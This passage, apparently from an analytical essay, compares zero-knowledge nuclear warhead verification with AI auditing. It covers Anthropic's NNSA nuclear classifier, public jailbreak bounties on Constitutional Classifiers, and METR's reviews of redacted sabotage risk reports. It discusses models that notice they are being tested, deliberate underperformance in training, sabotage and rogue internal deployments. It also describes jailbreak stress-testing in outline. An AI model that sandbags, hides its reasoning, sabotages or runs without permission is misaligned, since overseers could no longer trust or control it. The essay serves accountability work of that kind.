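| Beside the object | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

On average, every total matches what the detectors would show with no object. Individual totals vary randomly by about 35 (the square root of 1,200), and that variation must not reveal anything either. If the host put in exactly 900 and 400 bubbles, the totals would vary less behind the thick part than behind the thin one, and an inspector could eventually recover the picture from the noise. The host avoids this by making the preload with neutrons too. The preload then also varies randomly, and its variation and that of the measurement add up to the same amount everywhere.

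Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe how an inspection might go:

1. The host makes a batch of detectors. The inspector chooses which ones to use and can take the rest home to test.
2. The host preloads one set of detectors for each object, with no inspector present.
3. The inspector names the angle and the neutron energy, then assigns the sets at random to the reference warhead and the other objects.
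4. Both sides monitor the neutron source while it irradiates the objects.
5. They count the bubbles together and check whether the totals fit the agreed maximum.
6. The inspector picks some detectors to clear and expose again, to make sure that they work.

Suppose that there are ten objects, a genuine reference and nine fakes. The host's best plan is to prepare one genuine preload and nine fake ones. The inspector has a 1 in 10 chance of giving the reference the preload meant for it, in which case everything passes. Otherwise at least one object gets the wrong preload. If measurement noise hides the mismatch 10% of the time, the host's chance of escaping is

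0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19

or 19%. Philippe and colleagues think that this may be enough to deter cheating. The inspector can also repeat the test with fresh preloads and a new random choice.

| Rounds | Two objects, perfect measurement | Ten objects, mismatches missed 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 19% |
| 2 | 25% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.02% |

These chances of escape apply only if the inspector picks an angle and an energy at which the fake looks different from the real warhead. For example, in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) could use high-energy neutrons to detect the removal of 543 grams of tungsten from a simulated test object, but they used a lower energy to detect a change in the isotopes of a plutonium ball. Repeating the test at an angle that hides the difference wouldn't help much.

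### The test with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues tried the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood, with seven detectors preloaded for one arrangement of the cubes. When they tested that arrangement, the totals looked like random noise around the maximum. They then tried four fakes. Reversing the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube and removing one all produced totals that a genuine object would almost never give.

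The remaining fake had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine object would produce a result at least as unusual about 1.3% of the time, so whether the fake passes depends on the cutoff the two sides negotiate. If they reject any result that a genuine object would produce less than 5% of the time, they catch the fake but also reject one genuine object in 20. With a 1% cutoff, the fake passes. More rounds or higher bubble counts would make it easier to distinguish from a genuine object.

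This experiment tested the physics with simple objects, one angle and one neutron energy. It used no plutonium or uranium, and nobody tried hard to defeat the method.

A group at Sandia National Laboratories had already studied the 2014 proposal. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out that an honest host could reveal its secrets by accident. If the neutron source failed to start, the detectors would show the preload, a negative image of the warhead. A slightly misplaced object would leave visible edges in the totals, and even misplacements too small to notice could add up over many inspections. Cryptographers can repeat a proof thousands of times on a computer, but each of these measurements could take tens of minutes to hours. Marleau and colleagues doubt that anyone could make many more than a few dozen per object.

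The method's most serious limit is that it shows only that the objects are alike. Marleau and colleagues note that the objects could all match because they are all empty containers. The inspector therefore needs one warhead he already trusts, sometimes called a golden warhead. "You just need to know that one warhead is good," Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013). One proposal is to take it from an active-duty missile that the inspector picks. This seems sensible, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes, but it relies on the host's motives rather than on a measurement. The trusted warhead must also be present at every later inspection, so seals or guards have to protect it in between, possibly for years. In the 2009 exercise, some of the seals started to peel off the painted walls.

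### Commitments for AI audits

A company that wants to prove something about its AI safeguards has a big advantage over a nuclear power because copies of a computer file can be identical, so there is no noise and comparing them is easy.

The simplest tool is a cryptographic commitment, which lets somebody fix a document now and reveal it later. Glaser and Goldston suggested a physical version for the bubble detectors. The host wants to check the detectors for leaked secrets before the inspector sees them, but the inspector fears that the host will tamper with them. So the two sides photograph the detectors and leave the film undeveloped while the host makes its check in private. Once the host releases the detectors, the inspector can compare them with the developed photographs.

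The equivalent of the photograph for a file is a fingerprint, a short string that a public formula calculates from the whole file. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good formula nobody can find a second file that has the same one. A company could publish the fingerprint of its filter's rules on the day it releases a model. If a court or a cleared reviewer saw the rules two years later, anyone with the file could check that they were the original ones. Short secrets can be guessed, however. If the secret is a threshold between 1 and 100, an outsider can calculate all 100 fingerprints and see which one matches, so the company should add a long random number to the file before calculating its fingerprint.

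Fingerprints would help address the worry that a developer might test one version of a model and release another. Evaluators could also publish a fingerprint of their test questions in advance, so that nobody could accuse them of changing the questions after seeing the results.

A company that commits to a document can still refuse to open the commitment. It could also commit to ten versions and later reveal only the most flattering one. The arrangement works best if someone else sets the opening date and keeps a public list of all the company's commitments.

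### Testing with secrets on both sides

Answering some questions requires running the company's model on the evaluator's tests, but neither side will hand theirs over. One possible solution is a protected computing environment, a computer whose hardware hides a program and its data even from the machine's owner. The two sides agree on a program and check its code. The company loads the model, the evaluator loads the tests, and only the agreed result comes out, perhaps a single score. The hardware also signs the program's fingerprint, so both sides know which program ran.

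This is an information barrier for software, and it has the same two problems. The company must trust that the model can't leak out, and the evaluator must trust that the score is real. The signed fingerprint makes the score easier to trust than the British and Norwegian device's result was, but both sides now depend on the maker of the chip. Norway and the United Kingdom also warned hosts that harmless replies to separate requests might become sensitive in combination. An evaluator who could run thousands of yes-or-no tests might likewise learn a lot about a filter's boundaries.

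The 2026 Singapore Consensus favours this kind of test. It is a statement of research priorities from more than 100 participants in 13 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that evaluation would ideally be double-blind, so that the evaluator cannot access the model's parameters directly and the developer cannot learn exactly which tests the evaluator runs. They say that methods for building secure auditing systems are known to be possible, but that there is an "implementation gap" between what is possible and what is in place. Someone still has to build these systems and decide which tests need which level of access. Until then, companies and evaluators have to rely more heavily on contracts. The nuclear experience suggests that closing such a gap can take a long time, since researchers had been proposing systems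 for checking warheads since the 1990s and the British and Norwegian barrier was still a research tool in 2015.

Double-blind testing can also hide useful evidence from the evaluator. Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that a Claude 4.6 model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests couldn't give reliable evidence of how the model would otherwise behave. An evaluator who received only a score might have missed those remarks, unless the agreed program looked for them.

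Letting the inspector choose at the last minute is one part of the warhead protocol that needs no special hardware. Marleau and colleagues thought it was among the protocol's most important ideas and would work with many kinds of detector. An evaluator could use the same idea to check a company's claim that all its customers get the same filter, by sending test requests through ordinary accounts chosen at random after the company had set everything up. The company couldn't prepare a stricter filter for the evaluator because it wouldn't know in advance which accounts to give it to.

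### What the public can conclude

A zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who took part. Marleau and colleagues explain that Bob can't use the record to convince anyone else, because he and Alice could have invented it. This is useful in cryptography, but in arms control both sides want other countries to believe the result. An AI audit meant to reassure the public must also convince outsiders. Bob could take his choices from a public lottery drawn after Alice had filled the buckets. Outsiders would then know that he hadn't arranged the choices with her, although they would still have to trust his count.

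Even a proof that everyone accepts shows only that a hidden thing matches a description. If someone had proved that every radio ran TETRA's TEA1 cipher exactly as specified, an eavesdropper could still have found the key in under a minute, because the weakness was in the specification. Likewise, a company might prove that its filter blocks 99% of an agreed list of dangerous requests without revealing the filter or the list, but the proof is of little use if the list leaves out the worst requests. To judge the list, someone has to know what the worst requests are, and for nuclear weapons much of that knowledge is classified.

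## An AI filter built from classified nuclear knowledge

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier meant to detect attempts to use Claude to develop nuclear weapons. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile, and with the department's national laboratories. Anthropic needed their help because it couldn't easily work out by itself which questions would help a weapons programme.

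The filter sorts conversations in real time, much as a spam filter sorts email. It is supposed to let through discussions of nuclear energy, medicine and policy, and to flag ones that suggest weapons development. Anthropic added it as an experiment to its wider system for spotting misuse, where it monitors a percentage of Claude's traffic and, as described, mainly flags conversations rather than blocking them.

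### From secrets to indicators

Both sides had information they couldn't share. The NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They worked around this in five steps:

1. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment.
2. They used what they learned to write a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that a conversation may be about building a weapon. They wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
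3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the test.

The testing in the first step was already under way in 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that President Biden had just called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

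The makers have a strong reason not to publish the indicators, since a weapons designer could learn from the list which subjects matter. Writing a less sensitive version for Anthropic limited what a leak could reveal. But the filter may not cover subjects that were too secret even to hint at, and Anthropic would have no way of knowing.

### What 300 prompts can show

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and passed the other 5.2% as benign. It raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios corrected *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) because an earlier version had reversed the meaning of the 5.2% figure.

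FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the size of the test at more than 300 prompts. Anthropic's percentages also reveal roughly how many were benign. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so if *h* is the harmful share of the test,

0.052 × *h* = 0.038, which gives *h* ≈ 0.73

Out of 300 prompts, then, about 219 were harmful and 81 benign. The filter missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

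The filter flagged none of the 81 benign prompts, but this is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flagged 3.6% of benign conversations would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 81. This uncertainty matters because nearly all of Claude's traffic is harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that the filter reads 10 million conversations, 100 of them harmful. At the published detection rate, it would catch about 95 of the harmful ones. The table shows how many false alarms it would also raise.

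| True false-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Chance of no false alarms on 81 benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 360,000 | 0.03% | 5% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.09% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 92% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% | 99.9% |

In the third row, an investigator would have to check more than a hundred flagged conversations to find one harmful one. In the last row, about half the alarms would be real. Either filter would very probably pass the published test, so the test barely distinguishes between them. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm. To show that it is below 0.001%, it would need about 300,000.

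The classifier raised false alarms in real traffic when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging some conversations that were only about the news. According to Anthropic, a second tool that summarises groups of flagged conversations identified these as harmless. False alarms therefore create less work than the table suggests, since a person doesn't have to read each one. Anthropic didn't say how many false alarms there were.

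The detection rate is also limited as evidence because the filter and its test prompts both came from the NNSA's guidance. The test measured whether the filter follows that guidance, not whether the guidance covers everything dangerous. Anthropic also says the prompts were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and a real weapons designer would presumably try to be less clear. Anthropic's red-teamers (staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses) set off the filter without knowing it was running. This is mildly encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately concerning, and the company did not say how many got through.

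The filter's misses probably aren't random, because a wording that gets past it once is likely to do so again. If they were random, a 5.2% miss rate would be quite good protection against somebody who needs many answers, since three harmful questions in a row would all get through about 0.014% of the time.

### Is the danger real?

In October 2025, experts quoted in the press objected that nobody outside the project could judge whether the filter addresses a real danger. The published figures don't resolve that question. Claude may have learned enough about weapon design to be dangerous, or so little that the filter catches people asking questions Claude couldn't have answered usefully anyway. NNSA staff had spent a year investigating this, but the announcement gave none of their results.

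Anthropic says a private company can't easily assess nuclear risks alone because the information is sensitive, and that the risk needs watching as models become more capable. This is a reasonable case for building the filter before anyone has shown that the danger exists, particularly if the filter rarely disrupts ordinary use, but outsiders can't judge from it how much safer the filter makes them.

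The NNSA's approval isn't an independent review either. The agency doesn't work for Anthropic, but it helped design the filter and then checked the results against its own guidance. The five reviewers of Skipjack worked hastily, but they had not designed the cipher. A similar panel could read the NNSA's findings and the list of indicators, then tell the public whether Claude had given any answer worth blocking. Publishing that conclusion would probably reveal very little to a weapons designer.

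No independent assessment of the filter seems to have appeared since the announcement. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it co-founded. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool, but none seems to have announced doing so. The forum has a group working on nuclear risks. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publications on the subject may create "information and attention hazards", so experts will review anything the group produces before its release. In a research update, the forum said AI may accelerate existing threats to nuclear infrastructure rather than create new ones. That finding is about sabotage and the theft of materials, and it doesn't address how much a chatbot could help someone design a weapon.

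The arrangement also depends on good relations between the company and the government. On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safeguards (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). An order to stop using Claude may not prevent the NNSA from advising on a filter, but if the agency did withdraw, Anthropic would lose the people best placed to update the indicators and check the results.

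### A filter that the public could attack

Anthropic was much more open about an earlier set of filters, its Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the method. It starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should allow and forbid. The list allows recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. An AI model uses the list to write many example questions and answers, which other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise. The developers then train one classifier on the questions and another on the answers. The second scores an answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through.

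Sharma and colleagues published the constitution they used for chemical weapons but omitted some details of their approach "to preserve system security". So outsiders could see the general method and an example of the rules, but not everything needed to rebuild the filter.

The developers were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. Someone trying to build a weapon needs help with many steps and often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a single answer is of limited use.

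Anthropic first invited outsiders to test a prototype. The company told them how the system was built, gave them ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 active participants over two months and estimated that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. Participants sent in 113 reports, but none drew answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report had seemed to succeed because engineers had installed the filter incorrectly. A reviewer who saw only the design on paper would probably have missed that mistake.

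However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a filter is much easier to secure if it can refuse that much. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In an automated test with 10,000 artificial attacks, it cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a filter for chemical weapons content from February 3 to 10, 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) counts 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions. They held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

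If the test had ended after five days, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody had passed it. The company pointed out that participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the filter unchanged all week, while in ordinary use it could repair weaknesses and investigate suspicious users. But a real attacker can keep trying for longer than a week.

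### What the hours of attack prove

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A program that uses very little compute monitors Claude's internal activity during every conversation and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger classifier that checks both the questions and the answers.

| Test | Estimated hours | Forbidden questions | Universal jailbreaks |
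|---|---|---|---|
| Invited testers, prototype | 4,720 | 10 | 0 |
| Public test, February 2025 | 3,700 | 8 | 1 |
| Successor | 1,736 | 8 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is less impressive than it looks. Suppose the successor were exactly as weak as the filter in the public test, with one universal jailbreak for every 3,700 hours of work. The chance of finding none in 1,736 hours would then be

e<sup>−1,736/3,700</sup> ≈ 0.63

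or 63%. Testers differ in skill and the two tests used different questions, so this is only a rough guide.

A better comparison uses what Cunningham and colleagues call high-risk vulnerabilities, attacks that get at least half the detail of an unprotected model on more than five of the eight questions. Testers found 13 of these in about 695,000 attempts on the older type of filter, and one in about 198,000 attempts on the successor. At the old rate, they would have found between three and four on the successor on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by luck. The successor is therefore probably stronger, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

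The successor also refuses less traffic, though the size of the drop depends on the baseline. It refused 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial, which Anthropic calls an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older system, and the drop from that figure is only about a third.

Paid testers can also miss flaws that other people find. None of them found a universal jailbreak in an intermediate version of the filter, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Outside testing has often found published AI defences weaker than first reported. Anthropic says that government testers, who had much more access than the public, found weaknesses in its classifiers before and after it deployed them.

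A successful public attack proves that the filter has a weakness even if its rules are secret, but that secrecy makes a failed attack harder to interpret. The filter may be strong, or the attackers may not have worked out where its limits are. The test for measuring Anderson's slowdown, in which only one of two teams sees the design, could help distinguish these explanations.

Public attacks also can't show that a filter forbids the right things. Anthropic chose the questions, ran the grader and decided which jailbreaks counted as universal. In the test of the prototype, it chose questions that were safe to give strangers, so the participants weren't testing the filter on the most dangerous part of the subject.

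This would be a bigger problem for a public attack on the nuclear filter, because the organisers would have to publish forbidden questions as targets. They could use a decoy instead. The NNSA could write equally indirect indicators for a harmless subject, Anthropic could train the same kind of classifier on them, and the public could try to get past it. That would test whether a filter built from indirect indicators can withstand an attack.

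## Redacted risk reports at AI companies

Members of the public could test one of Anthropic's filters by attacking it, but they can't test claims about how the company trained a model or what its own staff use the model for. For these claims, Anthropic has tried outside review. It writes a report on the danger from its own models, shows the full text to an outside reviewer, and publishes a version with some passages removed. The reviewer then publishes an opinion on both the argument and the cuts.

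Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made the first attempt in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in which a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. The report was practice for duties that might later arise under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. Anthropic released it on October 28, 2025, with one review by an internal team and another by METR.

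### What METR saw

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the review began on August 20, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the full report with its proposed cuts. The team also received a draft of the internal review, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 was below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It asked for more detail on five subjects, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of staff breaking its policy on sabotage risks.

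METR also wrote an assurance checklist. This was a list of ten assumptions that its assessment would depend on, and Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. They included the following:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce the abilities METR was worried about.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in its training.
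- Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.
- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

Answers like these are close to an attestation, and METR tried to make giving false answers riskier. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, and it got permission to interview employees who had not yet read them, to see whether their accounts matched. METR had done only one interview by the time it published, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

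The checklist exposed one mistake. Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for writing down a bad intention may learn to leave it out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It seems to have been an honest mistake, and Anthropic might not have found it if nobody outside the company had asked. The public can read all ten assumptions but not the answers, apart from what METR disclosed about this one.

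### The four redaction tests

Anthropic asked METR to judge its cuts by four tests:

| Test | Question | METR's finding in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company remove, and how much? | Fairly small cuts, each marked where it occurs |
| Justification | Does the reviewer accept the reasons the company gave in public? | Yes. The passages could have helped people misuse AI or were commercially sensitive |
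| Balance | Do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency? | Yes. Publishing the passages would have brought little benefit, or done harm |
| Materiality | Do any of the cuts bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report? | Two sets of details mattered to METR's assessment |

If a company marks every cut where it occurs, and a reviewer who has seen the original confirms that no cuts are unmarked, readers know that the rest of the text is intact.

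The redactions covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and how its internal research was going. Only the filtering is plausibly a containment measure, since it can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. METR mentioned only one possible harm from disclosure, which was that it could help Anthropic's competitors. The argument that publication helps attackers therefore hardly applies to most of what Anthropic withheld.

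Commercial secrecy can still be legitimate, but it may not need to last as long as secrecy about dangerous information. Instructions for making a pathogen will be dangerous for decades, whereas details of how a company trained a model in 2025 will probably be worth little to a competitor within a few years. The company could publish them then.

Both material cuts concerned differences between models. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable at complex tasks to carry out serious sabotage, and that the same conclusions applied to Opus 4.1. METR needed to know that neither model was dramatically more capable than the one before it, and recommended that Anthropic summarise how it had ruled this out. According to the final report, Anthropic gave METR some details of how Opus 4.1 differed and an estimate of the growth in "effective compute" behind Opus 4. Effective compute is the amount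 of computation needed to reach the same performance without improvements in algorithms.

METR thought Anthropic was right to keep the details themselves secret, and said that no other redactions were material. However, METR could not directly verify the estimates of effective compute, so both it and readers have to trust Anthropic on them.

The review also changed the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR calls an issue significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the main conclusion. Some of the 12 remaining issues were new, so METR must have dropped at least 12 of the original 23. Anthropic had fixed or answered many of them, but METR published only the final list, so readers can't see what Anthropic first got wrong.

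### Who controlled METR's text

METR's reviews came with different terms, which also determined what METR could tell the public:

| Review | Company's control over the text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, October 2025 | Review and approval | METR removed one reference |
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Review, on the informal understanding that it was to catch leaks | Nothing |
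| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Removal of sensitive details, and a general veto | METR reworded one minor issue |
| Anthropic's section on automated research, May 2026 | The same | Nothing |
| Four-company report, May 2026 | No approval of the text, but each company could withhold its own information or leave | Companies removed some details, and METR made minor edits after they saw a draft |

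OpenAI also limited the questions METR could address in the gpt-oss review. Recommendations had to concern additional tests or better ways to bring out the model's dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed recommendations about safeguards. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine.

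One of METR's most urgent requests was that OpenAI set clear criteria for deciding when a model had reached the "High" level of danger. OpenAI answered that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it didn't tell METR what they were. METR could therefore judge how well OpenAI had measured the danger, but not whether the results should have led to a different decision.

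The March 2026 review covered Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed five passages from the public report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic labelled four of them as intellectual property. METR mostly agreed, but considered one of the four commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth as public safety, and METR would have added "operational security". METR thought that publishing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could release part of one passage with little harm. As in the pilot, most of the removed material was commercial.

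This time METR published reviews of both the February 11 draft and the revised March 3 draft, so readers could see how the report had changed. It advised readers to use the earlier review (METR, 2026). METR also listed two significant and six minor issues that were in the first review but not the second. For one of the significant issues, METR asked Anthropic to say more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, preferably in a testable form.

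Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If Anthropic had used its veto, people would have known that a review was missing. METR said it wanted future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block publication.

### Evidence that was never in the report

The four tests cover passages that the company wrote and then removed, but not evidence that it never put in the report. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not assess whether the answers belonged in the report.

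Some of the redacted material would have interested readers. They know of one example only because METR mentioned it. Anthropic told METR that its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a harmful side task had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

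Omissions caused a bigger problem in May 2026, when METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. The risk is that an AI system able to do scientists' work might speed up the development of weapons or of AI itself. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the section had no marked redactions to assess, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

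The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees on whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer they could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

Eleven people chose that answer, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It said in its report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. However, Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question again. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance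 below 50% and one didn't say.

METR (2026) called this a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it. One missing answer probably didn't change the level of risk, but the report described its main evidence incorrectly, and a reader who looked only for visible redactions would have found nothing suspicious. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded largely by its own tests and by the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion could easily think that the evidence in the report had proved it.

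### Four companies and a silent exit

In February and March 2026 METR tried to assess several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of unpublished information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which unpublished facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The public report concludes that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

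The agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, which METR described as notice, not a request for approval. METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR thought these terms were a meaningful improvement, which seems right because under the earlier terms a company could have blocked a conclusion it disliked.

In a redaction summary statement at the top of the report, METR said that, except where noted, none of the companies had withheld anything important to METR's conclusions. METR explained that companies could remove or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves, and that it mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The report left out several "interesting pieces of color" that supported METR's main claims, without noting their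 removal.

Each company could also leave the project at any time before it approved the release of any of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. By METR's account, a company could read its private report before deciding. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, the public report would still have shown four companies and carried the same summary statement. Readers can't rule this out, though there's no evidence that it happened, and the unflattering conclusion suggests that the companies that stayed could tolerate some criticism. In this respect the terms were worse than those for Opus 4.6, which let METR say that a review was under way.

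METR stood by its conclusions but admitted that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected its decisions. This was part of why it offered the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

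A commenter on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably true while the reviews are voluntary, and money alone wouldn't change it. METR's *Updates* reports that the group raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, but METR still can't examine an unreleased model without the company's permission. METR deserves credit for its candour about all this, which gives readers a reason to put less weight on what it left unsaid than on what it said.

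### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

Anthropic has since written much of this arrangement into its own rules. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months. It may remove passages to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, protect public safety or protect people's privacy, and it says that the list is not complete. It must disclose that each cut exists and aims to give a brief reason. (Some AI laws now set their own conditions for redactions.)

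Reviewers get nearly the whole report, because Anthropic may withhold a passage from them only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the passage is sensitive or might leak. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must judge the redactions by the same four tests METR used in 2025. They may not disclose confidential information, but Anthropic promises not to restrict them otherwise, even if they want to criticise its conduct during the review. A general veto like the one it held in March and May would be inconsistent with that promise.

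Anthropic also says reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff. They should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. METR's account of its own compromises suggests this rule matters, but also that a group that meets it can still feel pressure to keep AI companies working with it.

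The weakest part of the policy is the rule on when a review is compulsory. Two conditions must both hold:

1. The report covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic must have concluded that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that progress in AI has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research.
2. The report is "significantly redacted", which means that someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with it.

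Anthropic's leaders decide whether a model is highly capable. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps choose the company's directors) can find that a report is significantly redacted. Anthropic could therefore publish a heavily redacted report on a less capable model without outside review, unless the trust asked for one. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust gained the power to request reviews and approve the choice of reviewers in April 2026. Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside reviews, and METR reviewed parts of its August 2026 report that autumn. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting.

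### What a clean statement is worth

How much a reader should conclude from a reviewer's statement that nothing important is missing depends largely on how often that reviewer would speak up if something were. Suppose that 30% of risk reports hide something important, and that the reviewer never complains about a harmless redaction.

| How often the reviewer flags an important cut | Chance that something important is missing despite a clean statement |
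|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 28% |
| Never | 30% |

A statement from METR that raises no objection to a report's redactions is informative because METR does object in other cases. It identified material cuts in the pilot report, and in November 2026 it told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the most informative evidence about the speed of its research. METR's statement in the four-company report is less informative because METR set a high bar for objecting there.

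Readers also need to know what the reviewer means by "important". METR's statement concerned information important to its own conclusions about rogue deployments. Readers can't use it to judge which of the four companies was the most careful, because METR deliberately avoided comparing them.

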